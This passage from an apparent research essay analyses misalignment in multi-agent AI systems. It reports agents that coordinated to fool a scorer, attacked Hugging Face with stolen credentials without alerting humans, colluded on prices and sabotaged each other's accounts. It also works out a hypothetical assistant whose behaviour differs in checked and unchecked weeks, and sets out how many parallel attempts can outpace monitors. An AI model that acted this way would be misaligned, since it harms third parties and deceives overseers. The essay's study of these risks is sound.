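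### Agents that refused

Some agents did not take part. One worked out that another agent was probably uploading malicious data to Hugging Face, judged this malicious and decided to stay away. OpenAI quotes other agents that read the board, called what they saw unethical and declined to join in. Agents with the same weights, reading many of the same messages, sometimes made different choices, so a test of one instance could have missed how most of the others behaved.

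Partial refusals were more common. One agent kept using stolen credentials but wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. An agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the agent that had asked obeyed. The agent that vetoed it had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the board.

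Such limits rarely changed the course of the attack. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of these agents alerted one. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no way to do it. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority.

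### Cotra's assessment

Ajeya Cotra had expected to find a few agents stealing answers, and was surprised by the group's size, its efforts to undermine the scoring and the risks agents took for one another. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, she wrote, the incident felt more than 50 per cent of the way to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within six months, frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. Such a group could then recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company's work.

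Her estimate is a judgement about the pace of progress, and it relies on another jump of similar size. She also notes that these agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people. Her scenario requires a goal that outlasts the test, but not a group agent. Anderson observes that this group's goal stayed unambitious, although he expects agents with bigger goals to get stuck more often and so seek help more often. If the July agents were mainly seeking reward, a group like theirs should lose its purpose once the scores are settled. If they were mainly deferring to one another, it could adopt whatever goal was in the next persuasive message.

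## Can a system scheme when none of its components does?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July stated their plans openly in their reasoning, and nearly every one had its own reason to fool the scorer. A harder case would be a system that behaves like a schemer even though every instance is only doing its job. The bicycle maker's purchasing assistant might become such a system if a regular review determined which of its notes were kept.

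### What scheming consists of

A schemer in Carlsmith's sense understands its training, has a goal beyond the episode, and seeks reward as a means to power. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) identify up to four claims in looser uses of the word: that an AI system has goals people don't want it to have, that it pursues them without instructions, that it hides this because it knows people would object, and that it knows it is an AI system whose training it might influence.

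Both accounts describe a single thing that knows and plans. To ask whether a composite system can scheme, it helps to restate scheming as four features without specifying who knows: the system has a goal that extends beyond the episode, is sensitive to being judged, behaves well because doing so preserves its influence, and behaves differently when it gets the chance.

### Notes that pass review

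Suppose the assistant keeps a short guide for each of the few hundred parts the firm buys, all from the same five suppliers. Every Friday a worker reports on the week's orders for each part, and the finance department either passes or queries the report. The scaffold then replaces each guide behind a queried report with a copy of a guide whose report passed.

In most weeks, finance checks only that a report is complete and on time. One week in four, on dates in the firm's calendar, it also checks prices. Comparing five suppliers makes some reports late, so a guide's advice affects how often the reports that follow it pass.

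| Advice in the guide (invented figures) | Reports passed in an ordinary week | Reports passed in a price-check week |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the regular supplier | 98% | 50% |
| Always compare all five | 90% | 90% |
| Compare in price-check weeks, otherwise use the regular supplier | 98% | 90% |

Each week, the share of guides that contain a given piece of advice changes as follows:

new share = old share × pass rate ÷ average pass rate

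If the three kinds of guide start equally common, about 96 per cent of guides contain the mixed advice after a year. Any of the five suppliers could have become the regular one. Brandt did because the worker that drafted the first template happened to use it as the example. A line telling workers not to change the names in the template also survives, because finance queries unexplained changes. If Brandt then raises its prices by a tenth, it loses the orders in price-check weeks and keeps the rest.

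The workers interpret all this as house style. None of them wants Brandt to do well, and no engineer did either. Yet each feature of scheming has a counterpart in the system, with the weekly review corresponding to the episode.

| Feature | In a scheming model | In the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal beyond the episode | It wants an outcome that lies after the scoring | The preference for Brandt carries over from one review to the next |
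| Sensitivity to being judged | It works out when its conduct affects its score | The guides treat price-check weeks differently |
| Good conduct because it preserves influence | It expects good scores to bring power | Guides that lead to good conduct in price-check weeks stay in use |
| Different conduct when the chance comes | It defects when it expects to succeed | Orders go to Brandt at higher prices when nobody compares |

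### Is scheming a role that anything could fill?

The argument for calling this scheming has three premises:

1. Scheming is a functional role. What makes something a schemer is how its goal, its conduct and the judging of its conduct affect one another, whatever it is made of.
2. A role can be spread over several parts.
3. Selection can fit the parts together without a planner.

If all three are true, a system can scheme although none of its components does.

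Whether the assistant fills the role depends on what has to cause its good behavior. A scheming model behaves well because it expects to gain by it. The guides produce good conduct in price-check weeks because the scaffold has deleted most of the guides that didn't. Cuckoo eggs are a natural example of the same process, and few people would say that the egg has a plan. In some species it resembles the host bird's eggs because hosts throw out eggs that look wrong, and the chick later pushes the host's own eggs out of the nest.

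Carlsmith's definition excludes the egg and probably the guides too. He assumes an AI that makes and carries out plans using a model of the world, and he sees a case that scheming requires an especially high standard of such planning. We can distinguish planned scheming, where good conduct results from a forecast of its effects, from selected scheming, where good conduct results from the removal of whatever behaved otherwise.

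Even the weaker label needs evidence. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied on anecdotes and rarely considered more mundane explanations. A chimpanzee called Nim produced a string of 16 signs that only repeated a request for an orange. The mundane explanation for the purchasing assistant's behavior is that two sensible office rules happen to benefit Brandt. The firm could test this by running a second copy of the system that deletes guides at random. If the mixed advice spread just as often in that copy, the review wouldn't be what protects the preference.

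The preference is also less secure than a planner's goal might be. Carlsmith discusses a worry that a schemer's goal could "float around" during training, because the schemer would score the same whatever its goal was. Finance's review likewise doesn't favour Brandt over the other four suppliers. Only the line about leaving names alone keeps Brandt in place, and a copying error in that line could let another supplier replace it. What Carlsmith calls a goal-guarding schemer, which performs well to stop training from changing its goals, would try to prevent such a change.

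### The man in the room

Perhaps only a single mind can scheme. The best-known argument of this type is about understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese texts and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. By following the rules, he produces answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

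According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that, on this view, the thought experiment draws attention to the wrong candidate. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle thinks that anyone who insists some subsystem in him understands, just because the right answers come out, is assuming what needs proving.

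The same argument is harder to make about the purchasing assistant. An instance could read every guide at once, but it couldn't take in the months of reviews and deletions that explain why those guides are there, because those are events in the firm. Without those events, the good conduct in price-check weeks would have no link to the preference's survival. Also, unlike the man, who can't read the Chinese symbols, an instance can read the guides and might realise what they mean together.

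According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's wider aim is to refute functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of functional roles. If he is right, the assistant has no literal intentions, and it schemes only in the metaphorical sense in which a thermostat perceives a change in temperature. But the classes of motive are meant for predicting behaviour, and predicting that Brandt will get the unchecked orders doesn't require the assistant to understand anything.

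### What selection can build

Selection could assemble the scheme because each step brought an immediate benefit. Adding the rule about comparing to a guide that always used Brandt improved its result at the next price check. Carlsmith raises a similar issue for training, which would have to turn an ordinary model into a schemer through many tiny changes that each raised the reward. He thinks this is a serious objection but can't rule out that training would manage it, since people have had similar doubts about the evolution of eyes. A scheme that required an early sacrifice would be much harder to select. A planner could give up Brandt for a year to win finance's trust and then sign a ten-year contract, but the scaffold can't keep a guide for a benefit that hasn't arrived.

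Yang suggests another way scheming could appear without a schemer. He asked 11 models whether scheming is the best course of action, and all of them rejected it, although other researchers had seen several of them behave like schemers. He proposes that what looks like a coherent plot may consist of many small lapses, which could compound when models work together. He hasn't tested this on groups of models. Lapses alone would probably scatter orders among all five suppliers, so something has to push them in the same direction, as the review does here.

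### Services without an agent

The engineer K. Eric Drexler has long argued that advanced AI needn't be a single agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a world of AI services, each of which does a bounded task, such as translating a text, with limited time and resources. Some services develop new services, so together they could eventually do anything a general agent could. *Import AI 441* (Clark, 2026) credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services.

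Drexler rejects the assumption that a system of rational agents must itself act as a rational agent. A standard theorem shows that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. But this requirement is weak enough that even a system that does nothing can meet it, and a group doesn't necessarily meet it just because its members do. Services can compete or criticise each other's proposals, and a client can consult one without the other, which would be impossible if they were a single agent.

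Drexler still thinks such systems can have tendencies of their own, which he calls "tropisms", a word biologists use for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. Software that provides a valuable service without disrupting its own operation is the least likely to be scrapped, so an economy of services will tend towards self-preservation even if no service plans for it. Drexler thinks calling this a "will" would be like attributing a will to an ecosystem, which may be a useful perspective but doesn't make the tendency equivalent to a will. He also accepts that there is no sharp line between rational planning and reactions shaped by blind evolution. Selected scheming is a tropism in his sense, though an unusual one because it depends on whether people are looking.

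Drexler recommends preventing deceptive collusion with many diverse components, critics that can each expose a deception, and instances with no memory of earlier problems. Removing the memory would end selected scheming, but diversity would do little against it, because the workers have no agreement that a dissenter could break. In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that AI needn't acquire an animal's drive to survive, because developers optimise models for performing tasks and not for persisting. That may be true of the model behind the purchasing assistant, but the scaffold keeps or deletes each guide, so the guides in use are the ones that were good at persisting.

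Critics doubt that services would stay separate. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually and that weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. He expects firms to remove people who can't improve on the AI's advice, until one system makes all the decisions and perhaps has a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. Ngo also worries about an overseer trained to combine services for any task. It would need a broad understanding of the world and probably very long training episodes. If it had a goal, it could use the other services to achieve it. At the bicycle maker, the overseer would be the orchestrator, and any scheming would be done by that one component.

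### A planner made of services

Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer itself out of bounded services. That might avoid a scheming component without avoiding scheming. Drexler's own examples of services include one that predicts the outcome of an action and one that predicts whether people will approve of an outcome, which he values as a safeguard. Suppose the assistant's scaffold asks one instance to propose buying plans for the coming year, another to predict which plans finance will pass, and a third to count how many orders in each plan follow the template. The scaffold then chooses

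the plan with the most template orders, among those that finance is expected to pass

This loop comes close to planned scheming because it looks ahead, treats approval as a means, and adjusts when finance changes its methods. Yet each instance only answers a question as accurately as it can. Ngo points out that unless each service has a specific, known task, one could call every lobe of a human brain a service, and the combination would be as dangerous as any other agent. If an engineer wrote the rule for choosing plans, the scheme is the engineer's. But the scaffold might take the rule from a guide that had survived many reviews, and then nobody would have intended the scheme.

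### Surprise checks and attentive instances

Selected habits tend to fail in situations that didn't arise during selection, whereas a planner would adapt. Suppose that after the first year finance stops announcing its price checks but makes just as many. Workers with the mixed advice now use Brandt every week and often get caught. Guides with the advice to always compare outnumber the others by nearly three to one after another year and by about 200 to one after two. The system has adapted, but slowly and towards honest buying. A planner that wanted Brandt to win would have looked for another way to tell when finance was checking.

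This objection is right about the most feared kind of scheming, in which a model waits for an unprecedented opportunity, such as a chance to seize lasting control. No review could have selected notes for that moment. The objection is weaker for misconduct in situations that recur, and the instances can also adapt when circumstances change. For example, if Brandt closed its shop, a worker following the template might buy Brandt's spokes through a wholesaler.

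An instance can be clever enough to do this without representing the plan, so it need not be a schemer. The worker has to know that it should buy Brandt's spokes, but not that comparing prices in certain weeks protects Brandt's position. But if the scheme needs redesigning, and one instance works out how to satisfy finance's new checks so that Brandt can keep the other orders, that instance has the goal, the forecast and the reason for good conduct in one context. It is then an ordinary schemer, even if it got its goal from the notes. The loop of services is an exception, because several instances divide the redesigning between them.

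An instance that reads everything might also notice the pattern and object. To do so, it would have to compare the guides with the order records and finance's calendar, which a worker with a narrow job may never see together. If an instance noticed and told the manager with a probability of 1 per cent on each working day, independently of the other days, the chance of the pattern lasting 250 days would be

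0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

Readers would then be a good safeguard, but instances with the same weights and guides will probably keep overlooking the same things. A warning added to a guide would also tend to disappear, because workers who heeded it would spend longer on their reports and finish late more often. An instance that does notice the problem still has to tell someone outside the loop, which hardly any agent considered in July. If it stays silent because it wants Brandt to keep the orders, it has become a schemer, but if it thinks supplier choice is someone else's job, it merely knows what is happening.

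### Which kinds survive

Selected scheming without a scheming component is possible with only a memory that outlasts the instances, a judge whose attention is predictable, and a rule that keeps whatever the judge passes. Selection among prompts and notes already happens in working systems, though no experiment appears to have produced all four features together. Selected scheming can exploit only recurring situations, and it isn't scheming at all on Carlsmith's definition. Planned scheming by a whole system is possible in principle if the planning is divided among its components, as in the loop of services. The other cases are all cases of scheming by a component. They include the overseer with a long-term goal, the instance that redesigns the deception in its own context, and a group of instances that knowingly conspire.

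The bicycle maker could tell selected scheming from planned scheming by making one announced change to its checks, of a kind it has never used before, and watching the first week. Selected scheming would continue as usual and be caught. If the assistant adjusted at once and Brandt kept its unchecked orders, some part of the system would be planning. The firm could then search that week's contexts for an instance that had combined the goal with the forecast. If it found none, it should examine the rule the scaffold uses to choose among plans.

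## Rival ways to classify a composite system

Suppose the bicycle maker wants a short description of what drives its purchasing assistant, to help it decide what to test. It could describe only the model, or apply the existing classes to the whole assistant. It could also record what each model instance is trying to do and how that relates to what the whole assistant steers towards, or describe what determines which notes and prompts stay in use. Researchers have already published classifications of models, but the other three proposals are partly or wholly reconstructed from work with different aims.

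Three earlier cases are useful for comparing the proposals. The actor-critic pair pursued punctual delivery, although neither network did. The simulated consultancy left objectors out of its emails. The agents on the July message board worked together to fool a scorer and attacked Hugging Face while doing so.

### Describing only the model

Under the model-only proposal, a developer classifies the trained network and treats the scaffold, the notes and the other instances as its circumstances. Carlsmith and Mallen mostly work this way. Anthropic uses a finer-grained version in its August 2026 risk report, which assesses whether its most capable models could contribute to a catastrophe. It defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context, as quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Excluding honest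 mistakes, a computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or otherwise clearly objectionable, and if it could plausibly influence the model's output.

This approach handles the message board fairly well. A developer would say the model cheats on impossible tasks and defers to other agents, and could test a single instance for both tendencies. For the consultancy, the developer would say the model raises ethical concerns when it sees the whole request but seldom does when it sees a fragment. The actor-critic pair is harder, because neither network aims at punctual delivery. A defender could reasonably reply that the two networks count as one model because developers train them together, but two networks with different aims are already a small system.

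A classification that ignores circumstances also misses some causes of harm. If the assistant's preference for Brandt is stored in the notes, it can persist after the firm replaces the model. Mowshowitz reports a related objection from Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, that a model can bring about a misaligned state without any misaligned computation, for instance by setting up subagents carelessly. The agents that prepared financial projections for the consultancy may be an example, since their own work may have contained nothing objectionable.

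In the proposal's defence, a developer that sells one model to thousands of firms can't examine every scaffold. It does control the weights, and a harmful disposition in the weights is present in every system that uses the model. This is a good reason to classify models, but it doesn't show that classifying the model is enough for a firm.

### Judging the whole by what it does

*When is misalignment just a bug* argues that aligning the base model isn't enough, because what matters is whether the systems built on it are aligned. The essay defines an AI system as aligned if it reliably does what the people it works for intend, and respects the limits they set, in the situations where they use it. Shen and colleagues applied a similar standard when they scored whole consultancies. Neither work calls a whole system a saint, a reward-seeker or a schemer, so applying those labels to whole systems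 is a reconstruction.

The step works surprisingly well for the message board. A single reward-seeker that wanted as many total passes as possible would have a clear reason to run the experiments in which agents risked their own scores. The step also classifies the actor-critic pair, judged by its behaviour, as a reward-seeker, even though neither network has a concept of training. If someone falsifies the delivery records so that the rival supplier's late orders appear punctual, the critic learns from those records, its prediction for the rival rises, and the actor switches to the rival.

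That last result points to the flaw in the proposal. The classes depend on how training produced a motive and, in some cases, on what the model understands about its training, but nobody trained the consultancy as a whole. If its designers called it a schemer because it excluded critics, they might look for a secret long-term plan instead of restoring the limits its agents had lost.

A defender of the labels could use them only to predict behavior. "Reward-seeker" would then mean a system that follows the score when the score and the task conflict, and a developer can test any system for that. The bicycle maker could still use the label to predict its assistant's purchases, but not to find the part that needs changing.

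### Recording both levels

The third proposal is to keep a record with three entries:

component motives + link between them → system-level goal, or none

This is a reconstruction, although other researchers have supplied parts of it. Jørgensen and colleagues compare a causal model of the members with a causal model of the group, and Kulveit wants a theory that covers both levels. Anderson also distinguishes two explanations of how the July group made its members' failures worse. Contact with the group may have made each agent more misaligned, or the group may itself have been an agent that was less aligned than its members. Only the first explanation implies that the members' motives changed.

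In the actor-critic pair, the actor seeks high predicted reward and the critic seeks accurate prediction. The link is that the actor follows the critic's predictions, and the system-level goal is punctual delivery. In the consultancy, agents want to finish their subtasks and satisfy the client. The link is the division of work, which passes on the client's aim but loses some of the ethical limits. On the message board, most agents' motives matched the group's goal, and the link was the shared messages.

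A composite system can also have no aim as a whole. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three instances of the same model each had to convert the same program into a different language, and at first none knew about the others. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's work. Each instance had an obvious aim, but the three weren't working towards anything together. The conflict ended in a truce in 98 per cent of runs with Claude Mythos 5, but in most runs with two older models it ended by force or not at all. A developer would have trouble choosing a class for the whole group.

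Each composite system gets its own record, but the same links recur across systems, so lessons from one can apply to another. This answers critics who might call the proposal a filing system rather than a classification. Different links also need different repairs. If the members' motives match the group's goal, the developer may have to retrain the model. If limits got lost when the work was divided, the firm should rewrite the instructions. Each record can also be tested, because the system should stop steering towards its goal if someone cuts the recorded link. The proposal's main drawback is that it requires access to prompts, messages and notes, as well as experiments to find out what the instances are trying to do.

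### Describing what decides which parts last

The fourth proposal applies Mallen's idea of selection to prompts, notes and shared habits as well as weights. A developer would describe the process that keeps some prompts, notes and habits and discards others, rather than assign the system a motive. At the bicycle maker, that process could be the finance department's weekly review. Nobody appears to have defended this as a complete classification, but the dissertation *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* supports the idea behind it. The dissertation models the feedback loops that arise when agents act on the world and see the results. These loops can cause a system to optimise for something, with harmful side effects, even without an explicit training signal. The dissertation calls this in-context reward hacking.

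For the message board, the developer would point to the training that reinforced contact between agents, and could then predict that new agents would build another board after OpenAI erased the first, as they did. For the actor-critic pair, the recorded rewards determine which predictions survive. The proposal explains little about a single consultancy project, which ends before much selection can take place. It would predict that ethical caveats would gradually disappear if the firm reused the proposals that clients liked as templates.

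One could object that anything in use can be described as a product of selection, since it has survived something. The description is informative only if the developer can identify the rule that determines what is kept and can change it, as the bicycle maker could by deleting guides at random. Even then, the firm would learn which advice is likely to last, but not what an instance will do with it.

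### Comparing the results

| Proposal | Actor-critic pair | Consultancy | Message-board agents | What a developer would test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only (in print) | Two networks with different aims | A model that objects mainly when it sees the whole request | A model that cheats on impossible tasks and defers to peers | One instance in many contexts, including fragments of larger tasks |
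| Whole system (partly in print) | A reward-seeker | A profit-seeker that fits no class well | A reward-seeker that wants the most passes in total | Whether the system follows the score or the task when they conflict |
| Both levels (reconstruction) | A system-level goal with no matching motive | An assigned goal whose limits didn't reach every agent | A system-level goal with matching motives | Whether the steering stops when the developer cuts the link |
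| Selection (reconstruction) | Recorded rewards decide which predictions last | Little to describe in one project | Training favoured contact between agents | What lasts when the developer changes the rule for keeping things |

Recording both levels is the only proposal that gives a useful answer in all three cases. A developer still needs the model-only classes to describe the component motives. A system with lasting memory also needs an account of selection, since the record may be out of date within months. Labelling the whole system takes the least work, and may be all that a customer without access to the messages can do.

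### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Developers have more evidence about single models than about composite systems, so it matters how far that evidence applies to systems. Anthropic's risk reports are among the most detailed attempts to draw conclusions from single-model evidence. The February 2026 *Risk Report* had a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". The August report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model, Model 2, up to 15 July.

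As Mowshowitz explains, the August report separates pervasive misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It also expects little harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment, but is less confident about this. A central premise is that the models aren't good at acting covertly, so Anthropic would probably have noticed a serious problem. It nevertheless raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic is also less confident about Model 2 than it was about the models in earlier reports, because its most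 concrete tests no longer register gains in capability.

In one experiment in the report, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward on the episode. When a task mentioned a reward or a grader, the model often did whatever would score best, including things it hadn't practised. When nothing in the context suggested a score, it still seemed well aligned. It also cheated less when the prompt described the task as a test for cheating. If the bicycle maker tried out such a model on plain purchase requests, the model would appear to do the job well, but it might behave quite differently after the firm added a reviewer that graded every draft.

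### When many instances change together

Anderson argued in August 2026 that some safety cases would fail for this kind of reason. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In Anderson's view, even if a developer shows that its model has no misaligned goal that it pursues across many contexts, a goal that appears in only one context can still be dangerous if many instances share that context. For example, they may all read the same codebase, and similar instances tend to react in similar ways. They can also influence one another. A large group could therefore suddenly start acting against its instructions, even though the developer's evidence about the model was correct.

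This doesn't require schemers waiting for a signal. Anderson thinks that correlated failures are less risky than coordinated scheming, but that developers and outside evaluators still underestimate them. He considers Anthropic's assessment of present risk broadly reasonable, and notes that the August report acknowledges context-dependent misalignment, but thinks it gives too little weight to very widespread failures in the places where they would do the most damage. He expects many of its arguments to weaken as models improve and developers train more of them in groups.

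Anthropic has an answer in the same report. For most kinds of harm, a misaligned model would probably have to try many times, and monitors would catch at least one attempt. Suppose a monitor has a 5 per cent chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. Over 60 attempts, the chance of at least one catch is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

If one instance makes one attempt a day, the developer will probably have time to respond before the sixtieth attempt. If 60 instances act within the same hour, the monitor is just as likely to catch one of them, but the damage may already be done. The monitor's misses also may not be independent, because Anthropic's main internal monitors in the August report ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and checked the work of other Claude models. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family.

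Mowshowitz also suggests that a model's misalignment might be triggered by its confidence that nobody is testing it, in which case good test results would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. He points out that during one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old records after the events at OpenAI. He still thinks catastrophe is unlikely in the near term, but would be inclined to rate the risk as medium.

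Anthropic does treat the spread of misalignment as a separate question, and another of its risk assessments has a section on what limits the spread of context-dependent misalignment. But tests of groups are still rare. Apart from some basic tests of what groups of Claude Opus 5 agents can do, Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation in developers' published accounts of their models, a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena.

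Some behaviour, such as collusion, can appear only in such tests, because a lone seller has no one to collude with. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

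Redwood Research suggests a way to test for misalignment that spreads. In the usual safety exercise, a team of testers plays a hostile model and controls everything it does. In Redwood's version, the testers would control only a small share of the actions, perhaps chosen at random, and have to cause a failure somewhere else. At the bicycle maker, they might control one worker on one morning and try to get the other nine to bypass the manager.

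### Do rogue groups become more ambitious?

Anderson also claims, more speculatively, that groups of agents acting against instructions will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents. He says his core argument loosely follows one in a 2026 post by Oak Hu and Alex Mallen about how swarms of agents could indirectly lead to an AI takeover.

One reason concerns how groups form. An ambitious goal needs more resources, so an agent that has one is more likely to get stuck alone and look for help. Suppose 1 agent in 100 has an ambitious goal. If half of these agents try to recruit others, compared with 2 per cent of the rest, the share of recruiters with ambitious goals is

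(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.20

Ambitious agents would be 20 times as common among the recruiters as among all agents, though still a minority. In July, agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck, which fits this mechanism, but they were stuck on impossible tests rather than ambitious plans.

Anderson also expects goals to drift within a group, because an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to seek influence and spread that goal. Redwood Research expects long-term goals to prevail over short-term ones, because agents have less reason to protect short-term goals. The available evidence is less worrying. The July group stayed focused on its tests, and when Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to spread causes among agents, harmful causes generally did worse than harmless ones. Anderson accepts that it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more easily when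 agents try equally hard to spread them.

His last reason is that any process that removes rogue groups will tend to leave the most persistent and best hidden ones, and he infers that these survivors will be more ambitious. That inference is the weakest part of the argument, because a modest goal can be very persistent. The purchasing assistant might favour Brandt for years without developing a wider aim. The argument about how groups form is stronger, and researchers could test it by giving agents tasks of different sizes and counting how often they recruit others.

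### One agent or many?

People also disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack was mainly a failure of single agents or of a group. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a single-agent account, presenting the attack as a perfect example of an AI that training has made too eager to succeed. Such an AI wants to complete the task in front of it, repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and gain capabilities that will help it succeed in general. The post appeared before OpenAI researchers revealed, on 5 August, that the agents had coordinated.

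After that disclosure, Anderson put more weight on the group, noting that agents used attack methods that others had shared. He also cites a report from the UK AI Security Institute that instances of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories. Some critics went further and blamed the whole field of AI safety for long fixating on single, powerful agents. But the multi-agent account can be overstated too. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, criticises commentators who described the groups as secret civilisations, and thinks familiar stories about AI escaping human control primed them to do so.

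The two accounts are compatible, since eagerness to succeed explains what the agents wanted and contact explains how they divided the work. How much difference the contact made remains in dispute.

Anthropic had 45 agents search for software flaws while sharing a forum, and compared them with separate agents that each searched an assigned piece of code. On the code that both sets searched, they found about as many flaws for the amount of text they processed, so the group wasn't clearly more efficient. However, only 12 of the flaws were the same, so the group did find flaws that the separate agents missed. The agents with a forum also built their own tools and specialised.

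A direct test of the single-agent account of the July attack would give the same number of agents the same tasks and computing budget but no way to leave each other messages. If nearly as many broke into outside systems, the single-agent account would be enough to explain the break-ins. If very few did, developers would need to control the channels between agents as well as the agents. Only OpenAI could run this test on the research model behind most of the attack.
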